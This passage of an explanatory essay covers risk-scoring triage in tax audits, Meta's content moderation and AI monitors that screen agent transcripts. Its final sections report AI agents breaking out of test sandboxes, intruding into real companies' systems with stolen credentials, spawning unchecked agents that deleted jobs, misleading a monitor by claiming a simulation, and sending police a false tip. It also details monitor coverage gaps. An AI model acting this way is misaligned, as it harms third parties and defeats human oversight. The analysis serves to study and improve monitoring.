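| Chance of an error | 60% | 30% |
| Average underpayment if there is an error | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Errors found in 1,000 audits | 600 | 300 |
| Tax found in 1,000 audits | $0.6 million | $3 million |

A tax agency would audit simple returns if its risk score predicted whether a return contains an error, and more complex ones if the score predicted the amount of unpaid tax. An agency that wants few fruitless audits will prefer the first score, although the audits it leads to find a fifth as much money.

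Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate this choice for people claiming the credit. When they selected returns by the total tax underreported, Black claimants did not face higher audit rates than others. The gap tended to appear when the researchers aimed to minimise audits that found nothing, looked only for wrongly claimed credits, or limited the number of complicated returns. Large underpayments often involved business income, which Black claimants were less likely to report.

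This is strong evidence that the IRS could have avoided the disparity while still looking for unpaid tax, but the simulations don't fully allow for the cost of audits. Auditing a small business takes a skilled auditor much longer than mailing a letter about a child's address, so the IRS had a practical reason for its choice. In May 2023 its commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own early work supported the finding, and the IRS later said it would cut audits focused on the credit.

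### Over-checking one group under-checks another

When auditors' time is limited, extra audits of one group mean fewer of another. Suppose two groups each have a million taxpayers, and the agency can conduct 10,000 audits. If it audits the first group at four times the rate of the second, it will audit 8,000 people in the first and 2,000 in the second. If it chooses them at random within each group, an underpayer in the second group has a 0.2% chance of being audited, compared with 0.5% under an equal split.

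People in the first group face more intrusive checks, while more underpayers in the second go undetected. The records would then seem to justify the imbalance, because auditors would find 800 underpayers in the first group and 200 in the second, although both groups contain the same number. An agency that retrained its score on those totals alone could conclude that the first group deserved even more attention, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

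Auditing one group more than another can be sensible if that group owes far more unpaid tax. To know whether the group does, the agency needs evidence from outside its ordinary audits, which random audits provide.

### One set of audits for two purposes

Random audits are expensive, since most find little, so Henderson and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to collect revenue and estimate the tax gap with the same audits. Their paper, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, proposes the following method:

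1. A model predicts how much tax each return underreports.
2. The agency sorts returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. It gives groups with higher predictions a greater chance of selection, but leaves every return some chance.
4. Within the selected groups, it picks returns at random.
5. It weights each result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection, which gives an unbiased estimate for all returns.

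In tests on past random audits, where the true result was known for every return, the method found about as much unpaid tax as methods designed only to collect revenue, while keeping the estimate of the total unbiased. However, as with other weighted random checks, one large underpayment among the low-scored returns can change the estimate substantially.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS had begun using AI models to choose a smaller sample for the research programme but hadn't finished documenting them. The IRS also based its $696 billion projection of the tax gap for 2022 largely on data about compliance in 2014 to 2016, so the projection might barely reflect a form of evasion that has spread since then.

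### Is selecting a case an automated decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A country can allow such decisions by law if it also provides safeguards. Agencies therefore need to know whether choosing a case for review counts as such a decision.

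In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice counted a credit score as an automated decision. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, explains that the court read "decision" broadly and that banks refused credit in almost every case where the score was too low. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in people's protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score behind its decision and the credit agency, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

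The ruling alarmed the Dutch government, whose tax office uses automated rules to decide which returns a person examines. In March 2024 the state's lawyers advised that selecting someone for an extra check probably met all three conditions. Since no Dutch law specifically permitted it, much of the government's risk scoring might have been unlawful.

The Dutch data protection authority took a different view that October. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) allows agencies to select cases automatically without a specific law if they meet five conditions:

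1. They have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand.
2. They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. Selection has consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. Selection doesn't automatically have other significant effects, for example through sharing the result with other agencies.
5. The person can find out about the selection.

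The authority says an ordinary check doesn't normally count as a significant effect, even if it takes time or makes a mistake more likely to be found. Repeated checks year after year could count as one.

Çapkurt, a lecturer at Leiden University, disputes much of this. Testing for discrimination and informing people are legal duties, but whether Article 22 applies depends on how far the score controls what happens next, not on those duties. If an agency investigates someone only because of a score, Çapkurt argues, the choice to investigate is probably an automated decision. This reading seems closer to SCHUFA, where the outcome depended on the score's actual influence, although no court has yet applied that reasoning to Dutch tax selection.

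Amsterdam's trial of a welfare algorithm would probably pass either test. In 2023 the algorithm flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, and staff worked through a checklist before deciding whether to send an application for closer investigation. The algorithm chose cases more effectively than the manual process, but the city abandoned it because it couldn't rule out bias.

The Dutch advice is also a problem for score-blind review. The authority says an official's intervention is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection works. A review by a British employee who doesn't know that a model made the referral would fail that test, yet hiding the score helps employees judge the case on its merits. Çapkurt's interpretation avoids this conflict because the test is whether the official weighed other evidence, not what the official knew about the algorithm. An agency could also train staff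 in how its scores work without revealing the score in each case.

### Returns accepted without human review

The authority's advice also covers Dutch returns that no rule selects. The tax office assesses these automatically from the taxpayer's own figures and data it already holds, with no human involvement. The authority considers this lawful, for these reasons:

1. Profiling affects everyone, not only the people selected. If an agency marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also given the other 99% a low-risk profile.
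2. Passing over a return is therefore a decision based on profiling, but it has no legal or significant effect, because the tax office simply accepts the taxpayer's figures.
3. The tax assessment that follows does have a legal effect, but it rests on those figures and not on the profile.
4. Dutch law permits automated decisions that aren't based on profiling, and general administrative law provides enough safeguards, such as the right to reasons and the right to object.

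The authority also says that the assessment has to tell the taxpayer that the office used automated risk selection, and that the system should send a case to a person if an unexpectedly large bill could force someone into steps that can't be undone. It says the system should also look for mistakes that cost the taxpayer money, not only those that cost the state. A score built only to find unpaid tax would miss someone who forgot to claim a deduction.

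The second step is the weakest. The authority itself notes, citing court rulings on Ola and Uber drivers, that a favourable effect can still be significant. If a taxpayer's return contains a large error, not being checked may determine how much tax they pay. The conclusion is still reasonable for ordinary tax returns, since few people are harmed when the state accepts what they declare.

Leaving low-scored cases without a human reviewer would be much harder to defend where a low score denies someone help. A woman whom VioGén rates as low risk gets less police protection, which is clearly a significant effect. The Dutch advice shouldn't be read as general permission to skip human review of low-scored cases.

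### The government's response

In December 2024 the Dutch cabinet accepted the advice. *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024), from the ministries of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (BZK), Justice and Security, and Finance, concluded that agencies needed no new law to select cases for meaningful human review. The cabinet also declined MPs' request for a separate list of possibly unlawful tools.

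The authority then asked the tax office how it selected cases. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) reports more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Staff had based the criteria on general experience in 40% of the tools and on statistical analysis in fewer than 10%. They had tested very few for bias. Nearly 15% of the tools involved no human intervention, which isn't necessarily unlawful, because some selections have no significant consequences.

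Criteria based on staff experience raise particular concern about blind spots, because staff have mostly examined returns that earlier rules selected. They may be familiar with first-time homeowners' mistakes but know very little about errors on returns that nobody has examined.

In September 2025 the state secretary for finance told parliament that the data protection authority had been unable to establish whether the tax office complied with Article 22, and promised a plan (Ministerie van Financiën, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025). The authority called the plan a "solid basis" but warned of tougher enforcement if the work fell behind (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). The tax office aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to fix any faults afterwards.

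The government's wider response, Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), came in June. It said that, in the agencies studied, an employee always dealt with a selected case before any decision with legal effects. The evidence for this is limited. The underlying study, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* by Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), relied on a survey that 42% of agencies completed and interviews with 11 agencies. The researchers did not examine the tools in use, and some agencies were still working out which ones they had. The ministry has also reopened the question of legislation and will commission research into whether a specific law would protect people better.

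None of the authority's five conditions requires an agency to measure errors in the cases it accepts. The tax office has begun checking whether some groups are over-represented among the returns it selects, but a group could be over-represented because it makes more mistakes or because the rules miss mistakes made by other people. The office would need to examine a random sample of the returns it accepted automatically to tell which explanation is right.

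## Content moderation: review queues and what they leave out

A platform can estimate how much harmful content gets past its filters by having people label a random sample of what users see. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does this and publishes the results, which is more than most tax and benefit agencies do. But because the sample is drawn from views, it is weakest at measuring severe harm that few people see, which Meta's review queue is also likely to leave out.

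### How Meta ranks posts for review

According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post automatically if it rates the post as nearly certain to break the rules. Less certain cases join a queue for human review, along with posts reported by users. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes how automation routes each post to reviewers with the right language and expertise. Meta ranks the queue by three main factors: how severe the harm could be, how quickly the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

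Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about minor or clearly harmless posts, so ranking was a sensible change. But it also means that a person may never look at a reported post. Software resolves some reports alone. Others typically close after 48 hours if they keep ranking low, according to *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation. Meta also uses large language models to take posts out of the queue when they are very likely to be allowed, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

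Meta's account of the queue doesn't include a formula. Suppose a platform multiplies the three factors, with severity on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Reported post | Likelihood of violation | Severity | Expected views | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insulting meme | 60% | 2 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Threat to burn down a family's home, in local slang | 20% | 10 | 200 | 400 |

If reviewers can read 1,000 reports a day and 1,200 new ones score above 400, the backlog ahead of the threat grows by 200 a day. At that rate, reviewers will never reach the threat, even if the platform hires 10% more of them. The threat ranks low partly because the software doesn't recognize the slang and few people will see the post. Views are a reasonable measure of harm for a gory video, but a threat that few people see can still be dangerous if one of them is willing to carry it out.

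### Reports that closed unread

In August 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of armed men from Sudan's Rapid Support Forces holding a captive whose face was visible. Meta had designated the group a terrorist organisation about two weeks earlier. Three users reported the video four times, but the reports scored low for severity and virality, so no reviewer saw them. Meta's systems automatically closed an appeal under a policy introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta removed the video only after the Oversight Board raised the case in October.

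The video had fewer than 100 reactions, so its low virality score was probably fair, but its low severity score was a mistake. The Board asked Meta to check whether it had trained its video software on enough languages, dialects and conflicts. Human review might not have fixed everything, because ordinary reviewers could have removed the video for supporting a banned group, but only specialist teams could enforce the rule against identifying prisoners of war.

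The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) describes another post, which had about 20,000 views. A user reported it three times in February 2023, but the reports closed after 48 hours without human review. The post had been up for nearly two years before anyone reported it.

During the summer 2024 riots in Britain, users reported three Facebook posts that supported the violence. One called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. Meta's software cleared all three, then cleared them again on appeal. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), no person reviewed any of them until the Board took the cases. Meta's experts then removed the post about mosques but kept the other two, both likely AI-generated images, and the Board overruled them on those two. By the Board's reading of the rules, human review at Meta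 would therefore have fixed only one of the three mistakes.

These cases show that the queue can miss serious violations, but not how often it does, because the Board only hears cases that someone appeals and that it chooses to take. Reviewing a random sample of the reports that close after 48 hours would give an estimate of the queue's elusion rate, the share of those reports that involve actual violations.

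### Proactive rate and prevalence

Meta publishes a *proactive rate* for many kinds of violation. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as follows:

proactive rate = content acted on before any user reported it / all content acted on

It also publishes *prevalence*, which Meta's *Prevalence* defines this way:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content

Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break the rules. The platform finds and removes 19,000 of them by itself and removes another 1,000 after users report them. Its proactive rate is 19,000 of 20,000, or 95%, although 80% of the violating posts are still up. If users stopped reporting posts, the platform would remove 1,000 fewer and its proactive rate would rise to 100%.

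The proactive rate has the same fault as recall calculated from an agency's own records, but prevalence avoids it. If the 80,000 remaining posts get 1.8 million views and the removed posts got 200,000 before they were taken down, violating content accounts for 2 million of 1 billion total views, a prevalence of 0.2%.

Meta acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that its proactive rate for hate speech, then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". It had already written in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it. Yet the company still publicises proactive rates. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it announced that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Those figures don't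 show how many scam ads it failed to remove.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) contains the latest prevalence figures. In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views, or about 1 view in 500. Adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08%. For the rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda, the samples often contain too few examples for a precise estimate, so Meta gives only an upper limit.

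### What a sample of views leaves out

Meta samples views to measure how much harmful content people see, but this method gives little weight to harm in small groups. Suppose 2,000 threats each reach 50 people. Together they get 100,000 views, the same as one nude photo viewed 100,000 times. Among 1 billion views, the threats would add 0.01 percentage points to prevalence, and a random sample of 10,000 views would include one view of a threat on average. Meta can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily where violations are common, but the final figure still weights each post by its views.

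The sample excludes some harm entirely. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that produce more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct. For bullying, it counts only cases that people can recognise without deeper context, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Bullying and Harassment*. This could exclude a nickname that a whole school knows is cruel.

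Meta's global prevalence figure can also hide problems in particular languages. Meta samples content in several languages and is confident that the result represents the world, but it moderates content in many more. Even when a language is in the sample, a serious problem there may barely change the global figure. If 1% of views are in a language where prevalence is 1%, and prevalence is 0.10% everywhere else, the global figure is 0.109%. Readers of that language would see ten times as much harmful content as everyone else, but Meta's published range could still be 0.10% to 0.11%.

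Review capacity also varies by market. In one case before the Oversight Board, two reviewers removed a post that Meta's rules allowed as reporting, and no one reviewed it again because of the capacity Meta had allocated to that market. Meta (2025) publishes reports on Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires the largest platforms to break down some moderation data by official EU language, but no such requirement covers most of the world's languages.

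Prevalence estimates also depend on the people who label the sample. Meta may have two people label the same view, with a third to settle disagreements, but that doesn't help if they all misunderstand a dialect. In March 2026, Meta said its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence. That could make larger samples affordable in more languages. But if the AI resembles the software that filters posts, it may miss the same violations and make the estimates too low.

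### The case for removing less

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. It would also require more confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" (transcript in Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*).

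The stated reason was that the filters removed too many innocent posts. Meta estimated that in December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day and that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. In many triage systems, a false alarm mainly wastes a reviewer's time, but here it can silence someone before anyone has looked at the post. The rule for setting cutoffs should count that loss, which justifies a higher cutoff for automatic removal.

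Groups that defend free expression welcomed parts of the change. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, was encouraged that Meta had admitted how many mistakes automated flagging caused, and pointed to reports that these included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It thought less automated flagging and more staff for appeals were good ideas in theory, but condemned Meta's looser rules on hateful speech. FIRE (2025) also supported measures to reduce false positives.

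Low cutoffs have done damage. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered its cutoff for removing violent content. Quartz reported that software then removed a post and rejected the user's appeal, both based on a score and without human review. The Oversight Board criticised the lack of human oversight.

A platform can raise its cutoff for automatic removal and still score posts for lesser violations, though it would need more reviewers to check the uncertain ones. If it stops scanning for a kind of violation, a post that might have been scored too low gets no score at all and is missed until someone reports it. Meta kept some exceptions, such as automatically hiding bullying from teenagers. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (2025) criticised the company for announcing its changes "hastily" and not disclosing whether it had assessed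 their effect on human rights.

### What Meta's figures have shown since

Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. SMEX, a digital rights group, attributed this partly to Meta looking for fewer violations, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. A platform that makes 150,000 mistakes in 1 million removals will make 75,000 in 500,000 removals if its accuracy stays the same.

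Precision is a better test, because it doesn't automatically improve when a platform removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implied 80% to 90%, so its removals have probably become somewhat more accurate. However, the older estimate left out large spam attacks and may not be fully comparable.

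Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Social Media Today reported that proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters.

Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

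| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share tripled in 18 months, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase came from the new policy. If better-trained reviewers now recognise more violations, the 2024 figures were too low and the real increase was smaller. The fall in late 2025 does suggest that automatic detection affects how much of this content people see.

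Meta also told WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). But Meta had narrowed its definition of hate speech in January 2025. Its guidance to reviewers now permits a statement that members of a religious or ethnic group "kill", according to the Oversight Board. Because posts that once counted as violations no longer do, the reported figure could stay stable even if what Meta used to call hate speech increased.

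### Threats against members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party. It compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reported that abusive comments tripled and violent threats quadrupled. Ynet reported that total comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so readers can calculate the rates of abuse and threats.

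| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Threats and hateful comments rose by about two-thirds as a share of all comments, while the rate of bullying didn't change. Much of the increase in numbers therefore came from growth in the total number of comments, which happened after Meta began recommending political content again. The politicians still received four times as many threats.

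Even the higher rates are only suggestive evidence. AI models classified the comments with about 79% accuracy, and the study had no comparison group. Donald Trump also returned to the presidency that January, which could have made political comments angrier under any policy. Meta questioned the conclusions but said it couldn't comment fully without reviewing the research in detail.

The same study used Meta's data to examine whether user reports had replaced the filters. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while public reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Some of the 17.8 million lost removals would have been mistakes, and others would have involved posts that the new rules allow, so the drop isn't all missed harm. Meta was also trying to cut its least accurate removals, so mistakes may have made up well over a fifth of those lost removals.

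But user reports are a poor substitute when everyone who sees a post agrees with it. A politician's staff can report a threat in the comments, but the target of a threat in a closed group may never see it.

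## AI monitors that choose which model transcripts people read

Facebook users can report a threat that Meta's filters miss, but an AI agent may work for hours with nobody watching. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task itself by running commands, editing files or using websites. Its *transcript* records what it read, wrote and did, often including its written reasoning. Developers have far too many transcripts for people to read, so they use another AI model, called a *monitor*, to score them, and staff read the few it rates most worrying.

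The case for triage is as strong for model transcripts as for tax returns. In one 2026 investigation, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 20,000 people working full time for a year, and some of the transcripts cover more than 30 hours of an agent's work.

### Filter, monitor, reader

The process usually has three stages. First, a filter that needs little compute, such as a word search or a small model, picks out transcripts with some sign of trouble. A stronger model then scores or summarises those transcripts. Finally, a few people read the highest-ranked ones and decide whether anything went wrong.

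Reviewers often start from a summary. To detect misuse of models that can operate a computer, Anthropic used *hierarchical summarisation*, in which a model condenses activity records in several layers until a person can take in the result. Staff then reviewed the users whose activity looked harmful. Summaries save a lot of reading, but reviewers can't notice details that the summaries leave out.

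The middle stage can also discard many harmful transcripts. Anthropic described its own monitoring in an August 2026 report on its models' risks. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the first stage mostly did very well, and that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the correct flags.

That can still be a good trade. Suppose the first stage flags 100 harmful transcripts and 18,500 harmless ones, and the second stage keeps 40 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.5% to 29%. Staff who read 50 transcripts a week could finish the shorter list in three weeks instead of seven years. But no one would read the other 60 harmful transcripts, which the first stage had correctly flagged. As thezvi points out, this matters less if the second stage drops harmful transcripts at random than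 if it keeps dropping the same kind.

### OpenAI's 1,000 alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time, read what each agent had seen, written and done. OpenAI said this covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

The system monitored tens of millions of transcripts in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations, at most one in 20,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff for review at a rate of about 45 a week. Many of the alerts came from *red-teaming*, in which staff try to provoke or imitate misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

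The lack of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor can detect scheming. If an agent had schemed and the monitor had given its transcript a low score, there would still be no top-level alerts.

OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and had found other incidents too. This independent check rules out a monitor that misses nearly everything. But employees report what they notice, such as a deleted file or a strange message, and those cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find.

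Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 200 of them obviously and 800 subtly. Employees report 20 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches every obvious case and a quarter of the subtle ones would have 100% recall on the reported cases, but its true recall would be 40% (400 of 1,000).

The number of reports matters too. Even if employees had reported a random selection of misbehaviour, a monitor that caught all five reported cases could have a recall as low as 55%. If it caught all 20 of 20 cases, the lower limit would be 86%.

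Red-teaming is a better test, because staff know what they planted and can try to make it subtle. It can measure recall for the kinds of misbehaviour the red team thought of, provided the developer counts the attempts that did not trigger an alert as well as the ones that did.

### What Anthropic's monitors cover

Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of AI, but much less completely. Its monitors look for deception, sabotage, serious violations of the user's wishes, and attempts to weaken security or avoid oversight. Researchers then read roughly 50 transcripts a week, about as many as OpenAI's alerts would produce.

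How much the monitors read depends on the kind of traffic. One monitor reads every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, but not the prompts. A second monitor reads prompts and responses together. It covers a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of most other tool-use traffic, and everything the first monitor flags. It also reads 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently.

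A monitor that reads a random quarter of an agent's actions has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten harmful ones. The chance falls to about 2% if it reads a random 0.2% of the actions. The chance of catching the agent is lower in both cases, because the monitor may not flag a harmful action it reads.

Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in its monitoring but left the details out of the public version of its August 2026 risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the system for three weeks and found several more weaknesses. Some of these now have fixes, according to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

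The same post describes an incident that no monitor could have scored, because the employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

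### Three intrusions in 141,000 transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three intrusions into real organisations' systems.

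In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

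The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, so by July Anthropic had held at least one of the transcripts for about three months. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed either of those intrusions by then.

Anthropic's monitoring problem was mainly a lack of coverage. In its August security post, the company said its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those built by other companies. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran an automated review on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents all fell within the traffic that the monitors sampled at 0.2%.

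Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

### The fourth intrusion

The search of 141,000 transcripts was also incomplete. To work quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered this set in August while assembling files for METR's independent investigation. It contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

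That model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it from quitting. It tried seven more times. It also broke into a third party's systems, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

The July search could not have found this case, no matter how accurate it was on the transcripts it had. Anthropic found the set only because it had to compile a list for someone else. A developer could routinely look for such gaps by comparing the number of transcripts its monitors received with the number of runs in its compute bills or logs.

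### From 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million

Anthropic then searched much more widely, through about 481 million transcripts from its security testers, many other kinds of test, training environments and logs of agents started by other agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. Anthropic reports that the scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

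This is much better evidence than the July search, because it covers far more transcripts and doesn't depend on anyone guessing which tests had internet access. The first stage is also a sensible filter for this kind of harm, since a model can hardly break into an outside company without leaving some trace of a connection. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of harm. If an agent sabotaged code inside an isolated environment, its transcript might show no sign of internet access and never reach the second stage.

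Finding all four known incidents again is a weak test of recall. Even if the four had been drawn at random from all the serious intrusions, the scan's recall could still be as low as 47%. Earlier searches had already found these four, so they are probably easier to find than an incident that every search has missed.

Score misses are most likely among the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. The first stage involved detecting a connection, but the second involved judging whether what happened over it was serious. Anthropic's own tests show how that judgement can fail.

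### Reasoning that misled the monitor

After the incidents, Anthropic built new monitors that read an agent's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It then replayed the incidents to see whether these monitors would have caught them. They caught the others but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, the case that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. (Separate monitors that block actions in real time did catch this behaviour.)

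This is a clear score miss, because the monitor had the transcript and the transcript contained the evidence. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run separately, without the surrounding reasoning, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

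The monitor saw the agent's own explanation of events and accepted it, so the miss resembles anchoring in human reviewers. A developer could have one monitor judge only the actions and their results, have another read everything, including the agent's reasoning, and send the transcript to a person when the two monitors disagree.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor altogether would be a mistake, because it is often the best evidence of what the model was trying to do. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that its target was a real website. A monitor that is given only isolated results may also raise many false alarms, because a realistic simulation is supposed to look real.

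People can make the same error. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It later decided that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its staff had recognised that the intrusions were real, which the monitor failed to do for Mythos 5, but they still gave the models' explanations too much weight.

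Three or four replayed incidents are too few to estimate the new monitors' recall. The reason for the miss is more informative than the count, because it could affect any transcript where a model gives a plausible but mistaken account of its own actions. Using a monitor from the same family as the model it checks may make this worse if both tend to misread the same evidence. OpenAI has said it also checks transcripts with several monitors, including older models, which should help if their mistakes differ.

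### Flags that nobody logged

Between May 2025 and April 2026, 133 million contractor exchanges on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback ran without its bioweapon filters. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors took part. Flag logging was also off, so nothing from those exchanges reached a reviewer.

An empty review queue looks the same whether nobody has asked for dangerous help or the filter isn't running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment did not consider the feedback platforms. After discovering the gap, the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

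Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could at least review them later. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the high-risk transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

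Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5's recall. All 92 transcripts that staff read had already been marked high-risk, so they provide no information about harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 scored as low risk. The 30 random ones help check whether the red-teaming label was right, but even if all 30 were genuine red-teaming, up to about a tenth of the 378 could still be something else.

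Staff could have found the original fault much more easily by planting a test case. If they had sent one obviously prohibited request through the contractors' platform each week and checked whether it was flagged, they could have found the fault within days instead of eleven months. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Regular test messages on every platform would help it find them.

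### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness statement about a real unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of those pages had a form for tips.

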